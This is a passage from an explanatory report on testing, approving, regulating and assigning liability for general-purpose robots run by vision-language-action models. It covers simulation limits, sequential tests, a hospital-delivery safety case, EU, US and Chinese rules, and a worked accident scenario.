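These results support using world models to find failures, but not to prove that failures are rare. The simulated episodes lasted eight seconds, far less time than a hospital delivery takes. The model simulated contact with small objects poorly and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. If a simulator wrongly predicts the outcome of one run in 100, no number of simulated runs can show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 without real tests to correct the simulator's errors.

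Conventional simulators can also give misleading results. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 simulated scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had meaningfully acted. A robot that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5 percent.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct a simulator's bias by running some tests both in reality and in simulation, measuring the average difference, and adding it to the result of a much larger set of simulations. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 percent of the real tests and 82 percent of their simulated copies. If it succeeds in 80 percent of the larger set, adding the 8-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 88 percent.

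With 60 paired tests and hundreds of additional simulations, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent in two experiments. In a third, where the simulated outcomes barely correlated with the real ones, it gave no reduction. The experiments estimated average performance rather than the rate of rare failures. In one of them, the range of plausible values was still 16 percentage points wide after the correction, which is far too wide to establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

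### Stopping a test early

Engineers can also run fewer real trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. They need a *sequential test* for this, because it accounts for the repeated checks in advance. With an ordinary statistical test, checking repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment makes a false conclusion more likely.

In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed a sequential test for comparing two robot controllers. It needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. When one controller folded a towel successfully 92 percent of the time and the other 56 percent, the test could have stopped after 19 runs of each instead of 50. In another comparison, a single controller's success rate fell from 80 percent with familiar objects to 28 percent with unfamiliar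 ones, and eight runs in each condition were enough to detect the drop. A supplier could use a test like this to find out quickly that a new job is beyond a robot.

Small differences take many more runs to establish. Two controllers that succeeded 68 and 76 percent of the time were too close to separate after 100 runs each. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident answer would require allowing for about 500 runs each. Many robot studies use far fewer. In a worked example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one controller succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, which leaves an 11 percent chance that the second is actually better.

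Sequential testing lets a supplier reject a bad robot early, but a robot that has not failed still has to complete all 2,995 runs. A robot that fails on average once in 20 runs has a 95 percent chance of failing within the first 59, so the supplier can usually stop by then and skip the other 2,936.

Choosing tests carefully can also reveal a robot's weak points sooner than testing at random. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that picks the most informative conditions to test next, such as a particular table height or camera position. However, results from deliberately difficult tests cannot go straight into the $3/n$ formula, because they don't represent ordinary work.

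### A safety case for hospital deliveries

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sinha and colleagues argue that a safety case for a generalist robot must rely heavily on simulation and other offline tests, because testing dangerous situations in the real world is unsafe. They also recommend separating failures by severity, so that a broken arm counts for more than a late delivery.

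Suppose the warehouse robot is going to deliver supplies in a hospital. Its supplier might claim that, within the stated operating conditions, the robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries, and that its weight, speed and force limits prevent foreseeable contact from causing serious injury.

The *operating conditions* are the places, tasks, people and circumstances for which the supplier has shown the robot to be safe. For this robot, they might be:

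- **Places:** two adult wards, a storeroom, and the level corridors and lift between them.
- **Tasks:** carrying closed boxes of linen and dressings that weigh up to 10 kg, but no food, drink or medicine.
- **People:** patients and visitors may walk past, but only trained staff load the robot and receive its boxes.
- **Circumstances:** daytime only, at walking pace or slower, with a named version of the software and a named gripper.

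The next table lists the main hazards and the evidence for each. We assume that the brakes and safety filter are separate from the VLA, so updating the VLA doesn't change them.

| Hazard | Warehouse evidence that survives | New evidence needed | Does a VLA update reopen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a person | Braking tests at the same load and speed on a similar floor | Detection of people in wheelchairs, on crutches or lying on the floor | Only detection, if the VLA does it |
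| Dropping a box | Grasping tests with identical boxes | Trials with any new boxes | Yes |
| Catching a drip line | None | Trials with dummies and real tubing | Yes |
| Blocking a corridor in an emergency | None, because stopping anywhere was safe | Alarm drills on the wards | Yes, if the VLA chooses where to stop |
| Delivering to the wrong ward | Tests of the label scanner | Trials with the hospital's order system | Only if the VLA chooses the destination |
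| Spreading infection | None | Tests of cleaning and of what the robot touches | Only if the robot starts touching new surfaces |

Most of the evidence that still applies concerns the robot's hardware. The warehouse deliveries do not support the 1 in 1,000 claim for the hospital, because they were made in a different place with different people. To support it, the supplier would need 2,995 clean deliveries in the hospital, perhaps with a member of staff walking beside the robot at first.

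The supplier should also state the gaps in the case. No test has shown what happens if a confused patient grabs the robot's arm or a visiting child climbs onto it. The supplier cannot dismiss such behaviour as misuse, because ISO 13482, a standard for personal-care robots, covers reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, as Tsai and colleagues note. The supplier could run trials with actors, keep the robot away during visiting hours, or have someone accompany it.

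Some gaps are easy to miss because they lie in the assumptions. Tsai and colleagues state two assumptions that apply here. The first is that the software that does the task cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and the second is that the robot still has enough information, time and control to take a safe action. Both need evidence. For example, a filter that gets its picture of the corridor from the VLA is not fully separate from the VLA.

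Tsai and colleagues also say that a safeguard should withstand changes in the surroundings, the robot's own state, the commands it receives, the condition of its components, and physical properties such as the grip of the floor. The hospital could vary each of these in trials, for instance by parking a bed across the route, interrupting the robot while it is carrying a box, or wetting the floor. If the robot fails, the supplier can improve it or narrow the conditions it operates in.

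### Retesting after an update

When a supplier updates a VLA that all 20 jobs share, earlier test results for every job may no longer hold, because training for one job can worsen performance on another. If the supplier updated the VLA every week and repeated all 120,000 runs each time, it would need about 119 robots running tests day and night. Keeping a separate module for each job would avoid most of these runs.

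When failures are rare, showing that a new version is no worse than the old one takes more runs than testing the new version by itself, so a supplier would not save time by doing only the comparison. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing that failures had doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the supplier would need roughly 18,500 runs of each version.

A smaller set of tests can still catch serious damage. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a simulated release gate with five requirements, and a new version must meet all of them:

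- It grasps at least 92 percent of objects.
- It drops no more than 3 percent.
- It has no collisions.
- It takes at most 10 percent longer than a baseline.
- It misses at most 20 percent more grasps than the baseline.

A requirement of no collisions is stricter when the robot is tested over more runs. After 100 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

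Engineers should also write the criteria before they see the results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) summarises good practice for comparisons, which includes having someone who did not write the criteria score the runs, and alternating between versions without telling the scorer which is which. Otherwise a supplier eager to release an update may explain away its failures.

Since full retesting is expensive, the most practical policy is to update rarely. A supplier can collect several improvements, test them together and keep that version in use for months. It could correct urgent faults separately, changing as little as possible and retesting whatever the change might affect.

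### One fault in every robot

Suppose a supplier has 500 hospital robots that all run the same VLA. If the VLA mistakes a new type of drip stand for an empty coat stand, any robot that encounters this drip stand may make the same error, whether it is delivering linen, collecting waste or guiding visitors. Dividing the work into 20 separate jobs doesn't protect against the error, because every job relies on the same VLA.

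Robots from different suppliers may share faults too, because the suppliers may have built on the same language or vision model. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot model can inherit hidden weaknesses from such a model.

A second model that checks the robot's work may not help. If the checker is a copy of the model that made the mistake, it may approve every error.

Separately developed software reduces this problem but does not remove it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran the versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. People working separately can find the same parts of a problem difficult.

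Tests can have the same weakness. Choromanski and colleagues used one Gemini model to select hazardous scenarios and another to edit the pictures, then tested a VLA from the same family. The test might never have included a hazard that all these models failed to recognise. People provided a check from outside the family by scoring the simulated runs and recreating some of them with real objects. For the hospital robot, nurses could propose hazards from their own experience, and a bumper could stop the wheels on contact even if no model had recognised the hazard.

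A shared model also has a large advantage, because one correction can reach the whole fleet. If the drip-stand error occurs once in 10,000 deliveries, the 500 robots will make it about five times a day. The supplier can learn from the first few incidents and send a correction to every robot overnight. A hospital group with 500 porters would have to brief each of them and rely on them all to remember.

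The fleet can also gather evidence that no laboratory could. It makes 3 million deliveries in 60 days. If none of them causes an injury, that is enough to support a claim of fewer than one injury per million deliveries. But during those 60 days the supplier could not change the VLA, and patients would be exposed to the risk.

A correction can be faulty, so sending it to the whole fleet at once is dangerous. If it made the robots fail once in 100 deliveries, the fleet would have about 500 failures on the first day. Ten robots would have about ten failures, which is enough to reveal the problem. If those ten robots went three days without a failure, they would have made 3,000 deliveries, enough to support the 1 in 1,000 claim. The supplier should spread them across different hospitals, since ten robots in one building might never encounter the layout or equipment that causes trouble elsewhere.

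During those three days, the other 490 robots still have the original fault. The supplier can protect patients immediately by narrowing the operating conditions, for example by keeping the robots out of rooms with drip stands. This does not require retraining the VLA. If the fault is too widespread for that, the supplier may have to stop the whole fleet. Every hospital would then lose its robot deliveries at the same time, so each needs enough staff to carry the boxes by hand.

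## Who may approve a new job, and who answers for failure

If a fault forces a supplier to stop all its hospital robots, the hospitals will want to know who approved the robots for that work and who will pay for the disruption. Both answers depend largely on the robots' *intended use*, the purpose a maker declares for a product and the basis for its legal approval.

### Why intended use fits badly

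Approval by intended use suits a product that does one thing. The maker of an infusion pump states that it delivers drugs into a vein, tests it for that use, and writes the instructions to match. Regulators can then check the claim against the evidence. The maker can't easily avoid scrutiny by declaring a harmless use, because medical-device law in the EU and the United States takes advertising into account. A company that sold a robot "for moving boxes" while its adverts showed it lifting patients would struggle to deny the second use.

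The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), describes a machine's specific application as "the well-defined operations for which the product is designed". A robot that changes jobs has no such fixed purpose, because a robot controlled by a VLA will attempt almost anything its user types. If the maker declares a narrow use, such as carrying boxes, users may give the robot other jobs on the first day, but a broad use, such as "household and care work", covers more than anyone could test.

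A change of purpose can also bring a robot under a different law, even if its body, software and movements stay the same. A robot that offers its arm to someone getting up from a chair in a hotel lobby is providing customer service. If the maker sells the same robot to help people stand after a hip operation, it is probably a medical device.

It makes sense to keep intended use as the basis for approval, but to attach each approval to a specific combination of robot, job software, tool and place. The standards for factory robots already work roughly this way. The alternative is to approve a robot's general competence, much as a driving licence covers roads the driver has never seen. Test results don't support that yet, since even π0.7 succeeds much less often at new tasks than at familiar ones.

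### Standards for the warehouse, the home and the hospital

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), covers the robot and treats it as an incomplete machine. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers fitting the robot into a particular application. Part 1 drops the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. A warehouse that gives its box-carrying robot a blade for opening the boxes therefore has a new application to assess.

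ISO 10218 is written for workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. It also does not cover the risks of a robot that travels, according to BSI, the British standards body. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 26058-1, for industrial robots that move around on a stable base.

Robots that have to balance will get their own standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers any machine that could become unstable without power, whether it has legs or wheels. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. The draft applies only to industrial sites and excludes special hygiene requirements, so it would not settle whether a humanoid is safe on a hospital ward.

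When the warehouse robot moves to a home, ISO 10218 no longer applies, because that standard excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. The relevant standard is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal-care robots. A revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends it to service robots in homes and businesses. In June 2026 the revision was a final draft awaiting approval. BSI's standard for household robots, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), was a draft in January.

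In a hospital, the approval a robot needs depends on its job. A robot that delivers linen is a service robot. Neither ISO 10218 nor the revised ISO 13482 covers medical uses, so a robot sold to lift patients out of bed after surgery needs approval as a medical device. The table shows how EU law applies as the robot moves between these jobs.

| Place and job | Main safety standard | Status of the standard | Main EU product law |
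|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, moving boxes | ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 | Machinery Regulation |
| Warehouse, the same job on legs | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Machinery Regulation |
| Home, folding laundry | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision in final draft in June 2026 | Machinery Regulation, or the rules for household appliances |
| Hospital, delivering linen | ISO 13482 | As above | Machinery Regulation |
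| Hospital, lifting patients | Medical-device standards | Several, depending on the device | Medical Device Regulation |

The entry for the home is uncertain because the Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances. A washing machine with Wi-Fi, for example, falls under the EU's rules for radio equipment instead. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion covers a humanoid robot that does laundry.

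Standards are not laws, and a maker can usually find another way to show that a product is safe. But a company has little choice once customers or regulators demand certification, as Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea. Research offers limited help in filling the gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity.

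### When new software makes a new machine

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no transitional period, according to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It replaces a directive from 2006 and deals directly with software. A physical or digital change to a machine counts as a *substantial modification* if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
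- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine needs significant new protective measures as a result.

Whoever makes such a change has to carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements.

If the warehouse robot's owner fine-tunes it to handle a new size of box, the hazards stay the same, so this is probably not a substantial modification. If another company sells software that lets the robot carry hot soup, people nearby could be scalded. If the manufacturer did not plan for this use, and the robot now needs sealed containers and a lower speed limit, the software company has to assess the robot as if it were the manufacturer.

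The result is different if the maker planned the new job from the start. A machine that lacks only the software for an application its maker foresaw already counts as complete machinery, and its original assessment covers that application. However, the maker's risk assessment must also cover the software updates it foresees and any intended increase in the robot's autonomy. A company that claims to foresee 200 jobs must therefore assess the hazards of all 200.

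The regulation is hardest to apply when a user gives the robot a new job by typing a sentence. The instruction changes no parameters and adds no parts, so it is hard to call a modification. Typing instructions is probably better read as normal use of such a robot. The maker would then have to address dangerous instructions in its original risk assessment, along with other reasonably foreseeable misuse.

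New hardware can also need its own assessment. The European Union defines "interchangeable equipment" as a device that an operator adds to a machine to change its function or give it a new one, unless the device is only a tool, such as a screwdriver bit. A powered attachment for lifting people might qualify.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

Until 2026, the maker of a robot whose safety depended on AI could also expect to have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A of the Act's list of product laws to Section B, where those requirements do not apply directly. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

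*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. A robot maker could benefit from a single set of rules, but it will not know exactly what they require of its VLA until the Commission has written them.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so moving a robot from warehouse work to patient care can make the AI Act apply again. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the legal duties of its provider. If a company adapts the warehouse robot's AI to lift patients, and the device then needs approval from an outside body, that company becomes the provider. The original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out conversion to a high-risk use.

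A robot maker therefore has a reason to write "not for medical use" in its instructions. This protects the maker, but the job supplier may then have to approve a system whose training data and test results it has never seen.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. The Commission may reduce them where they duplicate another product law, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. In the meantime, medical-device law applies, and it places the manufacturer's duties on anyone who changes a device's intended purpose.

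AI developed and used solely for scientific research remains outside the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A university could use this exemption to train a robot for its own experiments, but a company that later sold the robot to hospitals could not.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, no federal agency approves warehouse robots before they go on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a robot if its intended use is medical. Makers of medical devices normally need the FDA's agreement before they release a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its robot's model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for that agreement.

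Congress addressed this in 2022 by allowing *predetermined change control plans*. Along with the device, the company submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and the possible benefits and risks of each. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed procedure.

Suppose the FDA has authorised a robot to help patients sit up. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the robot to recognise new types of bed. Each new version would have to find the patient correctly in a fixed set of test images and stay within a force limit in trials with dummies before release. The plan should also include tests with the old beds, because training on new ones can damage earlier skills.

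These plans help with updates but hardly at all with reassignment, because the FDA generally expects the planned changes to stay within the device's intended use. A plan can cover retraining the robot for a new bed, but the company would need a new application to train it to hand out medicine, even if the software took only a day to write.

### China's standards, identity codes and export licences

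China is quickly building rules specifically for humanoids. In early 2026 it released a national standard system for humanoids and other robots with AI. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* lists its six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Committees still have to write most of the individual standards within this framework. A draft guideline from August proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). They would include a method for grading what a robot can do, which could guide buyers better than a manufacturer's video.

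China's market regulator has begun approving individual standards for humanoid robots. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the regulator approved six, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings. That standard has the prefix GB/T, which China uses for recommended rather than mandatory standards.

Each humanoid is also to receive an identity code that stays with it from the factory to the scrapyard. By May 2026, a national platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 200 models, according to Global Times. An official at the institute behind the scheme said the codes would keep robots under control across industries and job positions. A code identifies the machine, but an accident investigator would also need to know which job software and gripper it was using at the time. The code will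 help much more if the platform links it to records of both.

China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the ministry opened the plan for comment from 3 to 9 December, along with plans for eight other mandatory standards, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. The consultation is about whether to write these standards, so makers have no binding text to follow yet. The ethics standard would require a robot to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on, protect private settings automatically, and get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. Global Times notes that it would also assign responsibilities to developers, manufacturers and operators.

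Days earlier, the science ministry had issued guidelines for robot research. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should provide ways for people to intervene, take control, and suspend or end a robot's work.

Export rules may matter more to a foreign buyer. From 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for certain legged robots. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) lists the criteria, and meeting any one of them makes a licence necessary. They include a loaded weight of at least 80 kg with batteries, a top speed of at least 20 km/h, and a range of at least 15 km. Two-legged robots are exempt unless someone could assemble them into a controlled system.

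China's export controls exempt most complete humanoid robots, but they cover data-collection and model-training systems designed for any kind of legged robot, and the technology for dexterous hands. UNN's *China is introducing export controls on certain robots* summarises the controls as an exemption for humanoids, which is not true of their software. A supplier might therefore be able to export a humanoid to a foreign factory without a licence but need one to export the tools for teaching the robot a new job.

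### Licensing the professional

Approving a robot as a product does not permit it to practise a profession. US states reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers. Software may generally provide legal information and standard forms, but it risks breaking these rules if it advises a person on their particular case. The line is hard to draw for a chatbot because users describe their own disputes and expect an answer about them. DoNotPay dropped its courtroom plan after threats from bar associations, before any court decided where the line was.

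A licensed lawyer can use the same software without this problem, but remains responsible for the advice and the court filings. A robot could work in surgery on similar terms, with a surgeon answering for its use. This arrangement is fair only if the professional can realistically check the work. A surgeon with half a second to notice a misplaced clip is much less able to do that than a lawyer with a day to read a draft.

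In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. The plan called for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software worked alone. If all 250 were correct, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2 percent. That is useful evidence about common mistakes, but a rare and deadly drug interaction could easily be missing from the sample.

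Renewing a prescription is also a favourable case because the patient already takes the drug, a doctor chose it, and the software needs no body. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would go further by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

Supporters of licensing argue that states could treat clinical AI somewhat like a trainee doctor. It would pass examinations, work under supervision, be permitted to do only a limited range of work, and be reviewed regularly. Product approval usually examines a device before sale, whereas a licensing board could monitor the AI's work with patients and withdraw permission.

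Software has no career to lose, so a board could instead give the licence to a company, require it to carry insurance, and name a person who must respond to complaints. The threat of losing the licence would then fall on people who can change the software.

The evidence behind a licence, like a robot surgeon's record, would apply only to the software version tested, so the licence would have to lapse after any update the board had not agreed to in advance. The licence would then resemble an FDA change plan, and critics could reasonably question what it adds. It would mainly add continuing oversight of how the system treats patients, which is worth having if the board has the staff and data to carry it out.

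The number of people one system can serve causes a problem that human licensing never had. When a board suspends a doctor, that doctor's patients have to find another. If it suspended a system that renewed prescriptions for a million people, most of them might need a doctor's appointment in the same month. A board could limit how many patients depend on one system until it knows human doctors could take over.

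Licensing by task looks more workable than licensing by profession. A state could allow a robot to renew certain prescriptions without implying that it can diagnose cancer. A versadroid would then hold hundreds of narrow permissions instead of one licence per profession.

### One accident, four parties

Suppose a maker sells a robot for carrying goods and states that it must not handle people. A separate company, the job supplier, sells software that lets the robot help patients sit up, using large soft pads on its hands. The job supplier assesses the modified robot and obtains the necessary approval. A hospital buys both the robot and the software. When the pads wear out, hospital staff fit smaller, harder ones and skip the trial the instructions require.

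The job software doesn't check which pads are fitted. The robot presses too hard on a patient's chest, and the supervising nurse hits the stop button at once. The robot should release the patient within half a second, but a faulty update from the maker makes it take two seconds. Two ribs break during the delay. The patient's losses come to €60,000.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified product, so the job supplier is liable for its software. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects in updates that it controls, so the robot's maker is liable for the slow release.

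The hospital's liability comes mainly from national law on negligence, which varies. A court might divide the loss like this, though the percentages are only an illustration:

| Party | Contribution to the accident | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job supplier | Software that did not check the pads | 40% | €24,000 |
| Hospital | Wrong pads and no trial | 40% | €24,000 |
| Maker | An update that slowed the release | 20% | €12,000 |
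| Nurse | None, since she reacted at once | 0% | €0 |

Under the directive, companies liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it, and the hospital's mistake does not reduce what they owe the patient. The patient could therefore claim the full €60,000 from the maker, which could then try to recover €48,000 from the others. If the job supplier had gone bankrupt, the maker might never recover the supplier's share. A maker that lets other companies write jobs for its robots should therefore check that those companies are insured.

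Small differences in the facts would change each party's share. If the nurse had dismissed a warning about the pads, the hospital would probably pay more, because employers usually answer for their staff's mistakes at work. The nurse could also face questions from her licensing body. But if the robot had already shown 50 false warnings that day, much of the blame would return to the job supplier.

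Selling jobs through its own app store gives a maker more control over safety, but also exposes it to more liability. If the maker had approved the job and sold it there, it would have consented to the modification and could be liable for the job software as well as its own update.

The directive would not apply to a volunteer who had published the job software free of charge, because it does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The hospital would then probably bear most of the loss, because it had chosen to install unapproved software on a robot whose instructions ruled out handling people.

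### Who should be able to load a job

The nurse in this example needed to start and stop the robot, but she did not need to be able to install new software. A hospital could divide the permissions like this:

| Person or company | Permission |
|---|---|
| Maker | Update the base software and the safety filter |
| Job supplier | Issue and update the job software |
| Hospital's robot engineer | Install an approved job on a particular robot |
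| Nurse | Start, pause or end an installed job |
| Patient | Make requests within the job |
| Anyone nearby | Trigger a safe stop |

Digital signatures can enforce the first three rows. The job supplier uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the complete job package, including the model's parameters, the force limits, and a list of compatible robots and grippers. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If someone changes even one parameter, the check fails and the robot rejects the package. The hospital can add a second signature to show that it has approved the job for a particular ward.

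A signed list of compatible pads would have helped in the accident only if the robot had also been able to identify the pads on its hands. With a chip in each pad, the robot could have identified them and remained off until staff fitted the right ones.

A valid signature shows where software came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is safe. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the robot needs an up-to-date list of versions it must refuse. Someone could also steal the secret key. Tsai and colleagues point out that an attacker may bypass authorisation, and that an authorised command can be physically unsafe. The safety filter therefore has to check the movements of approved jobs too.

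Signatures also don't restrict what people tell a robot to do. A nurse could ask a linen robot to help a patient out of bed, and its VLA might attempt it even though nobody had installed that job. Software outside the VLA should check each request against the tasks the installed job permits. People can also deliberately misuse a robot by giving it instructions, so permission to instruct it should never include permission to switch off its safeguards.

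The robot should log each job so that people can establish afterwards what happened. The log should record the robot's identity code, software versions and gripper, who authorised the work, and any alarms or stops, along with the forces involved. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone later alters an entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Since the maker, the job supplier and the hospital might all benefit from a missing entry, an independent organisation should hold a copy.

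Good records can protect a company as well as incriminate it. The Product Liability Directive allows a court to presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. In the example, the log would contain evidence of both the wrong pads and the two-second delay. Without it, the maker and the hospital could each blame the other.

Privacy limits how much data a hospital should keep. China's proposed ethics standard would require companies to delete personal data within set periods and erase everything when they scrap a robot. An injured person in the EU may have ten years to bring a claim under the new directive, or up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A hospital could remove patients' names from the technical log and keep it for that long, but delete the video after a few weeks unless someone has reported an injury.
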